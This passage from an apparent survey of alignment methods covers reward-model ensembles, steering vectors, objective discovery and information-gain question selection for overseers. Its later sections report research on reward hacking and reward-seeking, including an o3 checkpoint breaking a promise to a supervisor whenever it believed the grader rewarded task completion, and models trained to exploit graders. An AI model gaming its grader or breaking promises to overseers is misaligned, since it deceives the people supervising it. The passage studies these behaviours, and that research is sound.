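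Best-of-*N* contrasts have two weaknesses. If none of the 16 answers shows the harmful behavior, the overseer won't see it, even if some member would have scored it highly. The winning answers may also differ only in wording. Asghari and colleagues address the second problem by choosing a pair directly. For every pair among the 16 answers, each of the 100 heads predicts the probability that a person would pick the first. The program shows the pair for which these predictions vary most. In the lava table, the predictions range from 98 percent to almost zero, so the two routes would be a good pair to ask about.

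In one example, the task is to classify a remark about getting water from vegetables as positive or negative in sentiment. The pair of answers with the least variance across the ensemble was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." The second pair gives a person a meaningful choice, but it comes from disagreement across the whole ensemble, so neither answer is necessarily the one that any single head scores highest. An overseer who picks one of them corrects the scores without learning what a system with a particular objective would have done.

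### Learning from fewer choices

These ensembles have attracted recent interest largely because human feedback is expensive. Asghari and colleagues compared an ordinary procedure, which collects all its choices first and trains afterward, with one that updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices and uses the ensemble to select each pair. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the second procedure matched the performance that the first reached with 200,000. They also project a thousandfold gain in data efficiency at a million choices, but this extends the fitted curves far beyond the data. Not all of the gain comes from the ensemble, since a version that updated just as often but chose its pairs at random also did much better than the ordinary procedure.

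A larger reward model, based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, simulated these choices in place of people. The same model also scored the final results, so if it overrated long answers, a system that learned to write them would have counted as a success.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, took candidate answers from 30 language models in 12 families and used an ensemble of heads on a frozen network to select two per prompt. Another language model, Qwen 3 235B, scored the answers for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions. With the best selection methods, training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced better language models than training on 60,000 pairs chosen at random.

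The methods that look most like a contrast did not perform best. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, first for a language model trained directly on the chosen pairs (averaged over four benchmarks) and then for a reward model trained on them.

| How the program picks two answers | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| The pair whose outcome is most uncertain | +0.016 | +0.297 |
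| Two answers that each come top in a random draw of plausible scores | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One answer that comes top in such a draw and one that comes bottom | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Showing two likely favorites did worse than random selection for both language models and reward models. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to both answers tending to be similarly good, which makes the choice between them a weak signal. Picking the most uncertain pair did worse than random for language models. For reward models it did better by 0.019, just under the 0.02 difference the researchers treat as meaningful.

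This is a warning for anyone who hopes to use the same questions for training and for oversight. A strong answer next to a weak one makes good training data, but it may reveal little about rival objectives, because every member of the ensemble may already favor the strong one. Two favorites make poor training data on average, but they could still expose a serious mistake if one of them is what a system with the wrong objective would do. (The random draws in this study also set each answer's score separately, so they don't correspond to single coherent objectives as the members of an ensemble do.)

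Both studies measure how much a system improves per choice, but neither had a person compare two answers to work out whether the objective behind one of them was wrong.

### Members that share a mistake

An ensemble reveals a gap in the evidence only if its members fill that gap differently. If all five lava robots had happened to learn a penalty of zero, they would all have driven through the lava, and the standard deviation for the short route would have been zero.

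Gleave and Irving found early signs of this problem using real human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Their program took 16 comparisons at a time and obtained the human verdict on whichever seemed most informative, up to a total of 4,096. They tried choosing by disagreement within the ensemble, by the score from a randomly picked member, and by how close the predicted choice was to even odds. None of these methods was significantly better than choosing at random, and Zhou and Biyik later found the same for PreferenceEKF.

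To find out why, Gleave and Irving measured how wrong the ensemble was on each comparison. They trained one reward model on all the human data, treated its predictions as the truth, and trained ensembles on a sample of its choices. The correlation between the members' disagreement and their error was 0.36 at best, where 1 would mean that disagreement ranked the errors perfectly. They suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Their setup may also have understated the value of good questions, because the program could choose only among existing comparisons. Asghari and colleagues' program generates 16 new answers each time, which gives it more to choose from.

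The experiments with separately pretrained members confirmed part of this suspicion. Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles to pick the best of many summaries of Reddit posts, then used a larger reward model to compare each pick with the starting model's summary. The larger model scored the pick higher 90 percent of the time when the ensemble members came from different pretraining runs, 87.3 percent when they shared a pretrained model, and an average of 85.3 percent when a single reward model made the pick.

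But some mistakes survived even in the more varied ensembles because all the members rewarded them. In the human data on helpful replies, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers were in list format, which doesn't suggest that people wanted more lists. Yet when the researchers trained a language model to score well with the ensemble, lists rose to roughly half of its answers, and the same happened with three of the five members on their own. Models trained for good summaries produced summaries twice as long. Models trained for factual accuracy learned to avoid errors by being brief and leaving out numbers.

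Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to distance from the reward models' training data. Members of an ensemble tend to disagree about close calls among familiar answers. But training pushes a language model toward answers unlike any that people compared, and on those answers the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The researchers warn that epistemic neural networks may have this flaw too.

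Adding more reward models to an ensemble does not correct an error they all share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that averaging unbiased reward models brings a system closer to the policy people want. If the models share a bias, the system converges instead on the best policy for the biased average.

In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much an ensemble loses when its members' errors go together. Suppose *J* members make errors of typical size σ, with an average correlation of ρ between any two. The variance of the error in their mean score is:

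σ² × (1/*J* + ρ × (*J* − 1)/*J*)

This equals the variance for a smaller number of fully independent members, *J* / (1 + (*J* − 1) × ρ). The effective number drops quickly:

| Correlation between errors | 4 members are worth | 100 members are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Disagreement among reward models in an ensemble can be lowest when their mean score is least reliable, because correlated errors reduce disagreement but don't average out. If *J* models have errors with variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, then, ignoring constant offsets, their expected disagreement, measured as the average squared distance from the mean score, is σ² × (1 − ρ) × (*J* − 1)/*J*. For four models with independent errors, disagreement is 0.75σ² and the variance of the error in the mean is 0.25σ². With a correlation of 0.9, disagreement falls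 to 0.075σ² and the variance of the error in the mean rises to 0.925σ².

Analyzing the scores alone cannot uncover an error that all the members share. Suppose every member scores lists 2 points above otherwise equally good paragraphs. People may value lists that much, or every member may overrate them by 2 points. The scores are the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove that this holds in general, because adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Finding the shared error requires outside evidence, such as a person's judgment or a problem with a known solution. An overseer can supply that evidence, but a program that looks for disagreement gives them no reason to check lists.

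Afrin and Shihab also tested existing reward models. An ensemble of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models, which implies an average correlation of roughly 0.56 between their errors. At that correlation, an ensemble of any size would be equivalent to at most 1.8 independent models. This may be too pessimistic, since the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, and any mistake in that judge looks like a mistake shared by all four models. A second test used school math problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and about four problems in ten had at least one correct solution. When the researchers averaged the scores of five reward models, the top-scoring solution was correct for 10 percent of problems, about 3 percentage points more than with a single reward model. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not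 clearly improve on the plain average.

It is also unclear which kind of ensemble to build. *RewardUQ* compares separate heads, separate small add-ons inside the network, dropout and a Bayesian last layer, and finds that none is best in every case. The choice of starting model mattered more. Methods that keep the large network frozen did much better when that network had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million preference pairs. The drawback for oversight is that every head then inherits any mistakes the starting model learned from those pairs.

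### Training members to disagree

Researchers can train models to learn different hypotheses rather than rely on chance to produce them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) does this in two stages for data that several rules fit equally well.

In the first stage, several heads learn from the same labeled examples. They also make predictions on a second set of examples that nobody has labeled, taken from the situations where the system will be used. Training minimizes the sum of two main terms:

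error on the labeled examples + λ × dependence between the heads' predictions on the unlabeled examples

The second term is small when knowing one head's prediction doesn't help predict another's. A head could make this term small simply by giving every example the same label, so an additional term discourages that. The constant λ sets how strongly training encourages the heads to differ. In the second stage, a person labels a few of the examples on which the heads differ, and the program keeps the head that fits those labels best.

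For the lava robot, the labeled examples would be choices between routes on lava-free maps, and the unlabeled examples would be pairs of routes on maps with lava. Two heads could fit every labeled choice and still reduce the second term by scoring lava differently. An overseer's answer about a single pair of routes would then distinguish between them. With ordinary training, both heads might have ignored lava, and the overseer would never have been asked about it.

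The same method seems well suited to the list problem. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so a reward model that penalized lists could probably have fit the human choices about as well as one that rewarded them. A designer could take the unlabeled, list-heavy answers that a language model produces after training, and train a new ensemble whose members fit the original choices but disagree about these answers. At least one member might then score a plain paragraph higher, and the overseer would get to choose. This would extend the method beyond what *Diversify and Disambiguate* tested, which was ordinary classification, where each example has a correct label.

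Later reward-model ensembles mostly use gentler methods. Melikidze and colleagues, for example, penalize each head for moving away from its random starting weights, and relax the penalty as data comes in. This keeps the heads from becoming identical, but it doesn't make them differ on any particular kind of input. Asghari and colleagues' fixed random networks have the same limitation.

Forcing heads to disagree can also make them learn nonsensical rules. Many rules fit the lava-free choices, including one that gives a bonus to any route that crosses lava and ends with a left turn. A head that learned this rule would differ from the others but waste the overseer's time. A strong push for disagreement makes such rules more likely, while a weak one may leave a shared mistake in place. As with Bayesian REX, heads on a frozen network can differ only over features the network already represents.

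The unlabeled examples matter most. They are easy to collect because nobody has to judge them, but they must include the kind of situation in which the objectives favor different behavior. A designer who forgot about lava when writing the reward function could easily leave it out of the unlabeled maps too. Recordings from a robot already at work, or answers from a language model already in use, are a safer source because they can include situations nobody thought of in advance.

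## Steering a language model toward different values

The members of an ensemble differ by chance, so nobody knows in advance what each one values. With a language model, a designer can start from a named value instead, such as caring for others or personal achievement, and make the model answer as if that value came first. One model can then produce both sides of a contrast. (A designer could also put the same question to several companies' models, but would not know which value lay behind each answer.)

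The simplest method is to name the value in the prompt. Another is to change the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally to produce each word. Both count as *steering* because they change the model's behavior at run time without changing its weights. Light fine-tuning comes close to steering, since the designer trains a small add-on for each value, keeps the rest of the network fixed, and switches values by swapping add-ons.

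### Deriving a steering vector

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Llama 2-7B-Chat, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers, and after each one it represents every piece of text as a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations. Many concepts seem to correspond roughly to directions in the space of these activations, so shifting the activations along a concept's direction can strengthen the related behavior.

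*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) finds such a direction from pairs of nearly identical texts. In one pair, both texts offer a choice between $10 now and $100 after a week, but the first ends with the impatient answer and the second with the patient one. Since the texts are otherwise the same, the difference between the model's activations on them should mostly reflect the choice.

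Let *a*ᵢ⁺ be the activations for pair *i* with the impatient answer, and *a*ᵢ⁻ the activations with the patient answer. Their difference is *d*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ⁺ − *a*ᵢ⁻. Each difference also contains quirks of its particular question, so the designer wants one vector *s* that comes as close as possible to all *N* differences. That means minimizing:

sum over *i* of |*d*ᵢ − *s*|²

Setting the derivative to zero gives: sum over *i* of (*d*ᵢ − *s*) = 0. Solving for *s*:

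*s* = (1/*N*) × sum over *i* of *d*ᵢ = (mean of *a*⁺) − (mean of *a*⁻)

This is the *difference-of-means* steering vector. To use it, a program adds a multiple of *s* to the activations at the same layer each time the model generates a piece of text:

*a* → *a* + λ*s*

The number λ (lambda) sets how strongly the vector steers the model. At λ = 1, the activations shift by the average difference between those for an impatient answer and a patient one. At λ = 0 nothing changes, and a negative λ pushes toward patience. The same vector can therefore produce both the impatient and the patient versions for comparison, although a very large positive or negative λ tends to degrade the text.

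### One question under two values

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, give an example of a question whose answer depends on a person's values. Someone can take a fully funded six-month residency to produce a series on street vendors, with no boss and a free choice of cities. But this person feeds their sister's newborn twins in the late evening and organizes medication deliveries and rides for three older neighbors twice a week. The person asks how to think about what matters most.

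Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later model in the same family, recommended staying home when given no information about the person's values, citing care and dependability. When prompted to prioritize achievement and self-direction, it recommended the residency. Steering vectors and trained add-ons for those values produced the same recommendation. Both recommendations are sensible, so a person's choice between them reveals something about their priorities, not just which answer is more competent.

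The stay-at-home answer, however, reflects the model's default rather than a value anyone selected. To contrast two named hypotheses, a designer would ask the model the question twice, steering it once with vectors for achievement and self-direction and once with vectors for caring and dependability.

Steering can also damage the model's reasoning. When steered with both the vectors and the prompt, the model wrote that "staying with the residency might mean passing on the chance" to create something impactful, then recommended the residency anyway. An overseer might reject that answer because it is muddled, but a program would record the rejection as a vote against achievement.

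### Matching real people's values

The residency question is one of 1,501 that Poole and Jahanbakhsh generated to set values against each other. They took their values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, whose refined version has 19, including achievement, security, tradition and caring. The theory arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones close together and conflicting ones far apart.

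The researchers had value questionnaires from 959 people in the United States and selected 152 profiles that differed as much as possible. For each question and profile, they chose the two values with the highest scores:

*score*ᵥ = *u*ᵥ × *r*ᵥ

Here *u*ᵥ is how much the person prizes value *v* compared with their own average, and *r*ᵥ is its relevance to the question, which a language model rates as 0, 0.5 or 1. A value that isn't relevant to the question has no influence, however much the person prizes it.

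The researchers compared several ways of using the two chosen values. The prompt named and defined them, and listed relevant values that the person cared less about. For the steering vectors, the researchers used about 137 pairs of answers per value and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most, instead of averaging the differences. They trained the add-ons to favor one answer in each pair over the other. For comparison, some prompts contained no personal information, some gave the person's age, gender, ethnicity and politics, and some described all 19 values.

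A separate language model then rated how strongly each answer expressed each value. The match in the table is the correlation between the person's ranking of the relevant values and the answer's ranking.

| What the model received | Match with the person's values | Quality of reasoning (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| Demographic details | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| A prompt with all 19 values | 0.29 | 3.6 |
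| Steering vectors | 0.34 | 3.5 |
| A prompt with the chosen values | 0.37 | 3.8 |
| Add-ons | 0.38 | 3.7 |
| Chosen values in the prompt, plus vectors | 0.48 | 3.2 |
| Chosen values in the prompt, plus add-ons | 0.52 | 3.4 |

A prompt with a few relevant values worked better than one with the whole profile, which suits contrasts because they are meant to isolate one difference. The prompt also did slightly better than the vectors alone and damaged the reasoning less. On another model, Qwen3-8B, the prompt scored 0.54 both alone and combined with vectors, although the researchers tuned the vectors less carefully there. A designer who only needs a quick contrast may as well start with a prompt, which also works on models whose internals the designer can't access.

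Some values were harder to bring out than others. With the best method on Qwen3-8B, the match was 0.68 for people who put concern for everyone first but 0.47 for people who put achievement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the models' training in cautious, considerate behavior makes the more self-interested values harder to bring out. This could be a serious problem for oversight, because a model steered to show what a ruthless objective would lead to may produce a softened version, and the overseer may see nothing to worry about.

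People could only just detect the steering. In a separate check, 51 participants rated how strongly answers emphasized particular values, on a scale from 1 to 6. Naming the target values in the prompt raised the average rating for those values from 4.44 to 4.62, while ratings of other values hardly changed. The stronger methods might have produced a clearer difference. Participants rated each answer on its own, so the experiment could not show how well people tell two rival answers apart side by side.

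### When steering vectors push the wrong way

Braun trained steering vectors for 36 behaviors on Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 250 pairs for each, and tested them on 500 new multiple-choice questions per behavior. The vectors worked on average, but on about a third of the questions they made the intended answer less likely than it was without steering. This share ranged from 3 to 50 percent, depending on the behavior.

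A steering vector that has the opposite of its intended effect could be worse for a contrast than one that has no effect. Suppose a vector for caring makes the model less caring on one question. An overseer who prefers the more caring answer would then reject the answer steered toward caring, and the program would count that choice as evidence against caring.

Two measurements on the training pairs predict which steering vectors will be unreliable. One is how well the individual activation differences agree with their average. If activations consisted of only two numbers, differences of (2, 1) and (2, −1) would average to (2, 0), and so would (2, 3) and (2, −3). Both sets give the same steering vector, but it describes the first set much better. The usual measure of agreement is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The cosine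 similarity between each difference and the average is 0.89 in the first set and 0.55 in the second.

The other measurement is how far apart the two kinds of answer are along the steering direction. A program projects all the activations onto the line through the two means and computes:

*d*′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √[(variance⁺ + variance⁻)/2]

If the means are at 1 and −1 and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, *d*′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, *d*′ is 1 and they overlap heavily, so the same push has a much less predictable effect.

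Changing the format of the training texts did not solve the problem. Braun tried seven formats, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, and none was clearly best. The resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions, yet behaviors that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard to steer with the others. Braun concludes that some behaviors have no single direction that a fixed vector could capture. These tests covered one older model, so the failure rates may not apply to current models.

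A designer can at least run both measurements before steering and drop the behaviors that look unreliable. It would also help to have a separate model rate the finished answers, as in the study of value profiles, and to discard any contrast in which the "caring" answer isn't rated as more caring.

### Side effects on other values

A steering vector that changes its target value may also change others. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian et al., 2026) steered a model toward each of 20 values in an extended version of Schwartz's list and measured what happened to the other 19. Under Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle, a push toward achievement should also raise neighboring values, such as power, and lower those on the opposite side.

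The result depended on how the researchers made the vectors. They compared the angles between vectors with the positions of the values on Schwartz's circle. The correlation was 0.46 for difference-of-means vectors from the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and 0.51 for a related method. Vectors trained directly to produce the right answers promoted the target value about as well, but their correlations were 0.12 or less and their effects on other values were less predictable.

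Side effects complicate a contrast even when they are predictable. An overseer who rejects the "achievement" answer may be objecting to the emphasis on power that came with it. A follow-up contrast between achievement and power could separate the two. But side effects are harder to predict in the models people use as assistants. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, for example, the correlation for difference-of-means vectors fell to 0.24.

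When a model is steered toward two opposed values at once, one can dominate. *VALUEFLOW* (2026), a framework for steering toward several values at chosen intensities, shows that conformity dominates when paired with hedonism. A designer who asks for equal amounts of both therefore can't assume that the answer is an even compromise.

### Finding names for the hypotheses

Steering requires a value to steer toward, and a list of human values won't include everything a model has learned to value. For example, the ensembles in the previous section came to favor lists in answers, a preference that doesn't appear on psychologists' circles of human values. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, a method that looks for such objectives in the record of a training run and describes them in words.

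It requires the reward that each answer received and a series of *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training. The program then builds a list of objectives one at a time:

1. It finds prompts for which the objectives already on the list predict the reward badly.
2. A language model reads how the answers to those prompts changed from one checkpoint to the next, and proposes descriptions of the trend.
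3. Language models score the answers against each description, and the program picks the one that reduces the prediction error most.
4. The program keeps this objective only if several models score it consistently from its description and its average score follows a smooth trend over training.
5. It returns to step 1 until the list reaches the length that the user chose.

In the simplest version, the predicted reward is a weighted sum of the scores. Chen and colleagues applied the method to a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. In one run, the method gave a weight of 0.35 to specific, clear advice, 0.27 to longer answers and 0.08 to greater "permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". Someone who knew only that the reward model was meant to encourage helpfulness would probably not have thought to test for permissiveness.

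To check the list, Chen and colleagues trained a new model on the discovered objectives alone and scored its answers with the original reward. Its score was more than 90 percent of that of a model trained on the original reward, for several reward models and types of task. This percentage can overstate how much the list captures because it doesn't subtract what the model could score before training. If the model started at 0.6 and full training took it to 0.8, it would count as 75 percent without any training. The list could also omit a rare but dangerous objective without lowering the percentage much.

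The researchers tested for that kind of omission by running the method 34 times on the helpfulness reward model. It found at least one misaligned objective in 58.8 percent of the runs, as judged by a language model. Asking a language model once to list the objectives never found one, and using a fixed list of 15 candidates found one in 44.1 percent of runs. A designer who ran the method only once could still easily have missed the problem.

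Human judgments partly supported the list. Participants saw an answer from the originally trained model and chose the most similar of four others. They picked the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6 percent of the time, compared with 27.1 percent for the next best. In another study, people saw examples of how answers changed during training, chosen to illustrate one objective. They identified the objective from four options 39.9 percent of the time, while guessing would give 25 percent. Because they usually failed to identify it, an overseer may need the objective's written description alongside the contrasting answers.

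A designer could use such a description to produce one answer that follows the discovered objective and one that avoids it. The overseer would then see what the reward had been encouraging, even if every member of an ensemble agreed on it.

### Acting on a value and holding it

A steered answer addresses what the model would do if it held a certain value, not whether it holds that value. The same weights can produce a convincing answer when steered toward achievement and another when steered toward caring, so neither answer is evidence of what guides the model without steering.

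Watching the unsteered model may not show which objective it follows either. During training, an automated *grader* usually scores a model's answers. A model that tries to do what its users want and one that tries to please the grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls trying to please the grader *reward-seeking*. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, measured it by changing what a model believes about the grader and checking whether its behavior changes to match.

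Stating the grader's preference in the prompt did not work well, because models sometimes recognized a test. In one case, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals that treated the preference as fact. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never how AI systems responded, so the models had no behavior to copy.

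A single changed belief would still be ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader likes double quotation marks in computer code and starts using them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like them too. The documents therefore set the grader against another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, who wanted the opposite. Another copy of the model read documents with the preferences swapped. For any behavior *f*, the measure is:

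gap = (rate of *f* when the grader wants *f* and the other party doesn't) − (rate of *f* when the other party wants *f* and the grader doesn't)

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 1, and one that always follows the other party has a gap of −1. If neither preference matters, the gap is 0. (For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds first, since a rate that is already close to 0 or 100 percent has little room to move.)

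They applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
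|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

An evaluator who saw only the 9 percent might have concluded that the late checkpoint was fairly honest. The other copy shows that this honesty depended heavily on what the model believed about the grader. In a test about falsifying regulatory reports, the gap was also much larger for the late checkpoint than for the early one. On harmless coding style choices, the gap in favor of the grader grew over training, while the gaps between users, leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little.

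To test the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one each to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap always favored the party the model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to the training, because the original model already favored the grader and the preference for users was the weakest of the three trained preferences. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes the measure's accuracy less certain for models with mild or mixed tendencies.

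A further check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit their graders. The average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 points for OpenAI's original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for Redwood's version, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account on OpenAI's alignment blog, notes that these results fit Redwood's judgment of how strongly each model had taken to exploiting its grader.

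The measure shows only whose preferences a model follows in a particular kind of task, so it can't test for any given value. Højmark and colleagues suggest that changing a model's beliefs could reveal other tendencies too. To test whether a model cares more about neighbors than careers, a designer might train one copy on documents in which a certain choice helps a neighbor and harms a career, and another copy on documents with the effects reversed. If the model does care more about neighbors, its choice should change with its beliefs.

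However, fine-tuning on such documents may itself change a model's behavior. Both sets made the early o3 checkpoint break its promise much less often, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so much. The difference between the two copies' rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

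## Finding situations where rival objectives lead to different behavior

A designer may have hundreds of rival objectives and hundreds of thousands of situations in which to compare them. Since the rivals lead to the same behavior in most of those situations, a program has to estimate in advance how useful an overseer's answer about each one would be. Some researchers measure how much an answer would reduce uncertainty about the objective, and others measure how bad a mistake about the objective would be.

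### Information gain

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. If each hypothesis has a probability *p*, then:

entropy = −(sum over hypotheses of *p* × log₂ *p*)

Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits, and a single certain hypothesis has 0. *Information gain* is how much asking a given question is expected to reduce this entropy.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use an equivalent formula that makes the logic clearer:

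information gain = H(answer) − average over hypotheses of H(answer | hypothesis)

Here H is entropy. The first term is the program's uncertainty about which option the person will pick. The second is the person's own uncertainty, meaning how unpredictable their answer would be even to someone who knew what they wanted. The best questions are therefore easy for the person to answer, with answers the program finds hard to predict.

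For the lava robot, suppose that hypotheses A (no lava penalty) and B (10 points per lava cell) each have a probability of one half, and that the overseer follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 0.5. On a map without lava, the overseer compares a 6-step route with a 7-step route. The shorter route is 1 point better under both hypotheses, so the overseer picks it 62 percent of the time whichever is right. The answer has an entropy of 0.96 bits, all of it due to the overseer's random errors. Knowing the right hypothesis would not lower that entropy, so the information gain is 0.96 − 0.96, or 0 bits.

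On the map with lava, the short route is 4 points better than the detour under A and 16 points worse under B:

1. Under A, the chance of picking the short route is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5 × 4)), or 88.1 percent.
2. Under B, it is 1 / (1 + exp(0.5 × 16)), or 0.03 percent.
3. The average of the two is 44.1 percent, so the program expects the short route 44.1 percent of the time and the detour 55.9 percent. The entropy of that answer is 0.990 bits.
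4. The person's own uncertainty is 0.527 bits under A and 0.004 bits under B, which averages 0.266 bits.
5. The information gain is 0.990 − 0.266, or about 0.72 bits.

A vote for the short route is stronger evidence than a vote for the detour. It raises the probability of A from 50 to more than 99.9 percent, while a vote for the detour raises the probability of B only to 89 percent, because a person who wanted A would still pick the detour by mistake 12 percent of the time. The same question yields less information when the person is less reliable: 0.15 bits when β is 0.1, 0.93 bits when β is 1, and one bit when the person never makes a mistake.

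The second term of the formula matters a lot in practice. Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with an older method, volume removal, which picks the question expected to rule out the most hypotheses. A household robot unsure how fast to move might use volume removal to ask whether someone prefers 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second. That question splits the possible speeds in half, but nobody can tell the two options apart. Bıyık and colleagues prove that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a pair of identical options, whereas information gain gives such a pair 0 bits.

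Fifteen people then tried both methods in two simulated tasks, and 12 tried them with a real robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions per task, half from each method, without knowing which method had produced each question. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behavior that the robot learned from those questions.

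Still, an informative question may not show how behavior would differ under rival objectives. In the simulations, the program chose from 500,000 pairs of trajectories made of random actions, so a robot with a sensible objective might not take either one. A designer can fix this by restricting the search to behaviors that are best under at least one of the rival objectives.

### Assisted Robust Reward Design

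He and Dragan use information gain to choose whole environments. Their program works alongside a designer who is writing a reward function for a self-driving car. Its *designer model*, which says how likely the designer is to write a particular proxy reward, is the likelihood from inverse reward design, with the scores added up over every environment the designer has worked on. The loop runs as follows:

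1. The designer writes a reward function that works in the starting environments.
2. The program uses the designer model to update its belief, a set of 500 particles.
3. It draws 64 new environments at random and estimates the information gain of each, which means planning a route for every particle in every environment.
4. The designer sees the environment with the highest estimate and watches what the car would do there.
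5. The designer revises the reward function, and the program returns to step 2.

To estimate the gain in step 3, the program has to predict what the designer would write next. He and Dragan simplify this by assuming that the designer would write the intended reward function exactly. The program treats each particle in turn as the intended function, updates its belief as if the designer had just written it, and calculates how much uncertainty would remain, without considering later rounds.

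The designer can revise the reward function in joint mode, where the new version has to work in every environment so far, or in independent mode, where it only has to work in the new one, which is easier. The designer can also add a missing feature. For example, someone who had forgotten lava could add a lava count after seeing the robot drive through some. The program would then use all the earlier reward functions to compute what they imply about the new feature's weight.

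#### Results with simulated designers

In the test task, a car has to merge into the leftmost of three lanes while avoiding two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward function has six weights, covering speed, control effort, lane position, and distance from cars, obstacles and the edge of the road. The designer could choose from about 274,000 arrangements of cars and cones. A separate set of about 91,000, in which the other cars tended to start closer, represented the situations the car would meet after release.

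He and Dragan compared their information-gain method with choosing test cases at random and with choosing the most difficult ones. They defined difficulty as the sum of 1/distance over all the cars and cones, so crowded scenes rank highest. Over nine rounds, from six starting environments, their method led to lower regret on the held-out roads than either alternative, in both joint and independent mode.

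The difficulty ranking did worse partly because it kept proposing similar crowded scenes, which earlier revisions had probably dealt with already. Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In one, the self-driving car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars. The program was searching for environments where its particles led to different routes, not for crashes. But when many plausible objectives call for a different route from the current objective, the current objective has a good chance of being wrong there.

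#### The study with robotics experts

He and Dragan also recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution. After 10 minutes to get used to the features, the experts designed reward functions over four rounds with each of the three methods. Nobody knew the "true" reward function this time, so the researchers counted how often the resulting car broke any of seven rules:

- driving too fast
- driving too slowly
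- braking, accelerating or steering uncomfortably hard
- hitting another car
- hitting an obstacle
- leaving the road
- entering the wrong lane while merging

The information-gain method led to the fewest violations on average in the held-out environments. The experts also rated how well the car behaved in each proposed environment under their latest reward function. By these ratings, information gain found failures better than the difficulty ranking did.

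In several of the environments that experts rated as the clearest failures, the car broke none of the seven rules. In three of these, it narrowly missed a collision. The rule against hitting other cars doesn't cover near misses, and none of the rules covers tailgating either. He and Dragan use these cases to argue against the common industry practice of searching for test cases by counting rule violations. Such a search can find only the kinds of failure that somebody has already written down, whereas a person watching a near miss can see that something is wrong without having a rule for it.

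The evidence from people is encouraging but limited. Results from fourteen colleagues in one simplified driving task are a weak guide to how ordinary users would do. The experts also saw only what their current reward function would make the car do, not what rival reward functions would make it do, so the study tests the search for situations more than it tests showing people the contrast.

The search also depends on which maps the 64 random draws include. If one map in a hundred had lava, 53 percent of rounds would include no lava, and every map in those rounds would score 0 bits for distinguishing A from B. Later rounds would draw new maps, but these help only if the map generator can produce lava.

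### Choosing between reward functions

Mindermann and colleagues' Active Inverse Reward Design keeps the environment fixed and chooses which reward functions the designer compares. It scores each possible question with the same two-term formula. The simplest version starts with a pool of 100 random reward functions and computes in advance the behavior each would produce. It then builds a question one reward function at a time, always adding the one that raises the information gain most. In simulations, this shortcut did as well as searching through 10,000 random questions.

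A series of small questions can reveal more than a single large one. If a designer picks the best of five reward functions, there are only 5 possible answers. If the designer compares them two at a time, the choices can eventually reveal the full ranking, and there are 120 possible rankings. Large questions did better in the first round, since a designer with more options can get closer to what they want. But after as few as five rounds, small questions, even random ones, did better than letting the designer choose freely from the whole set.

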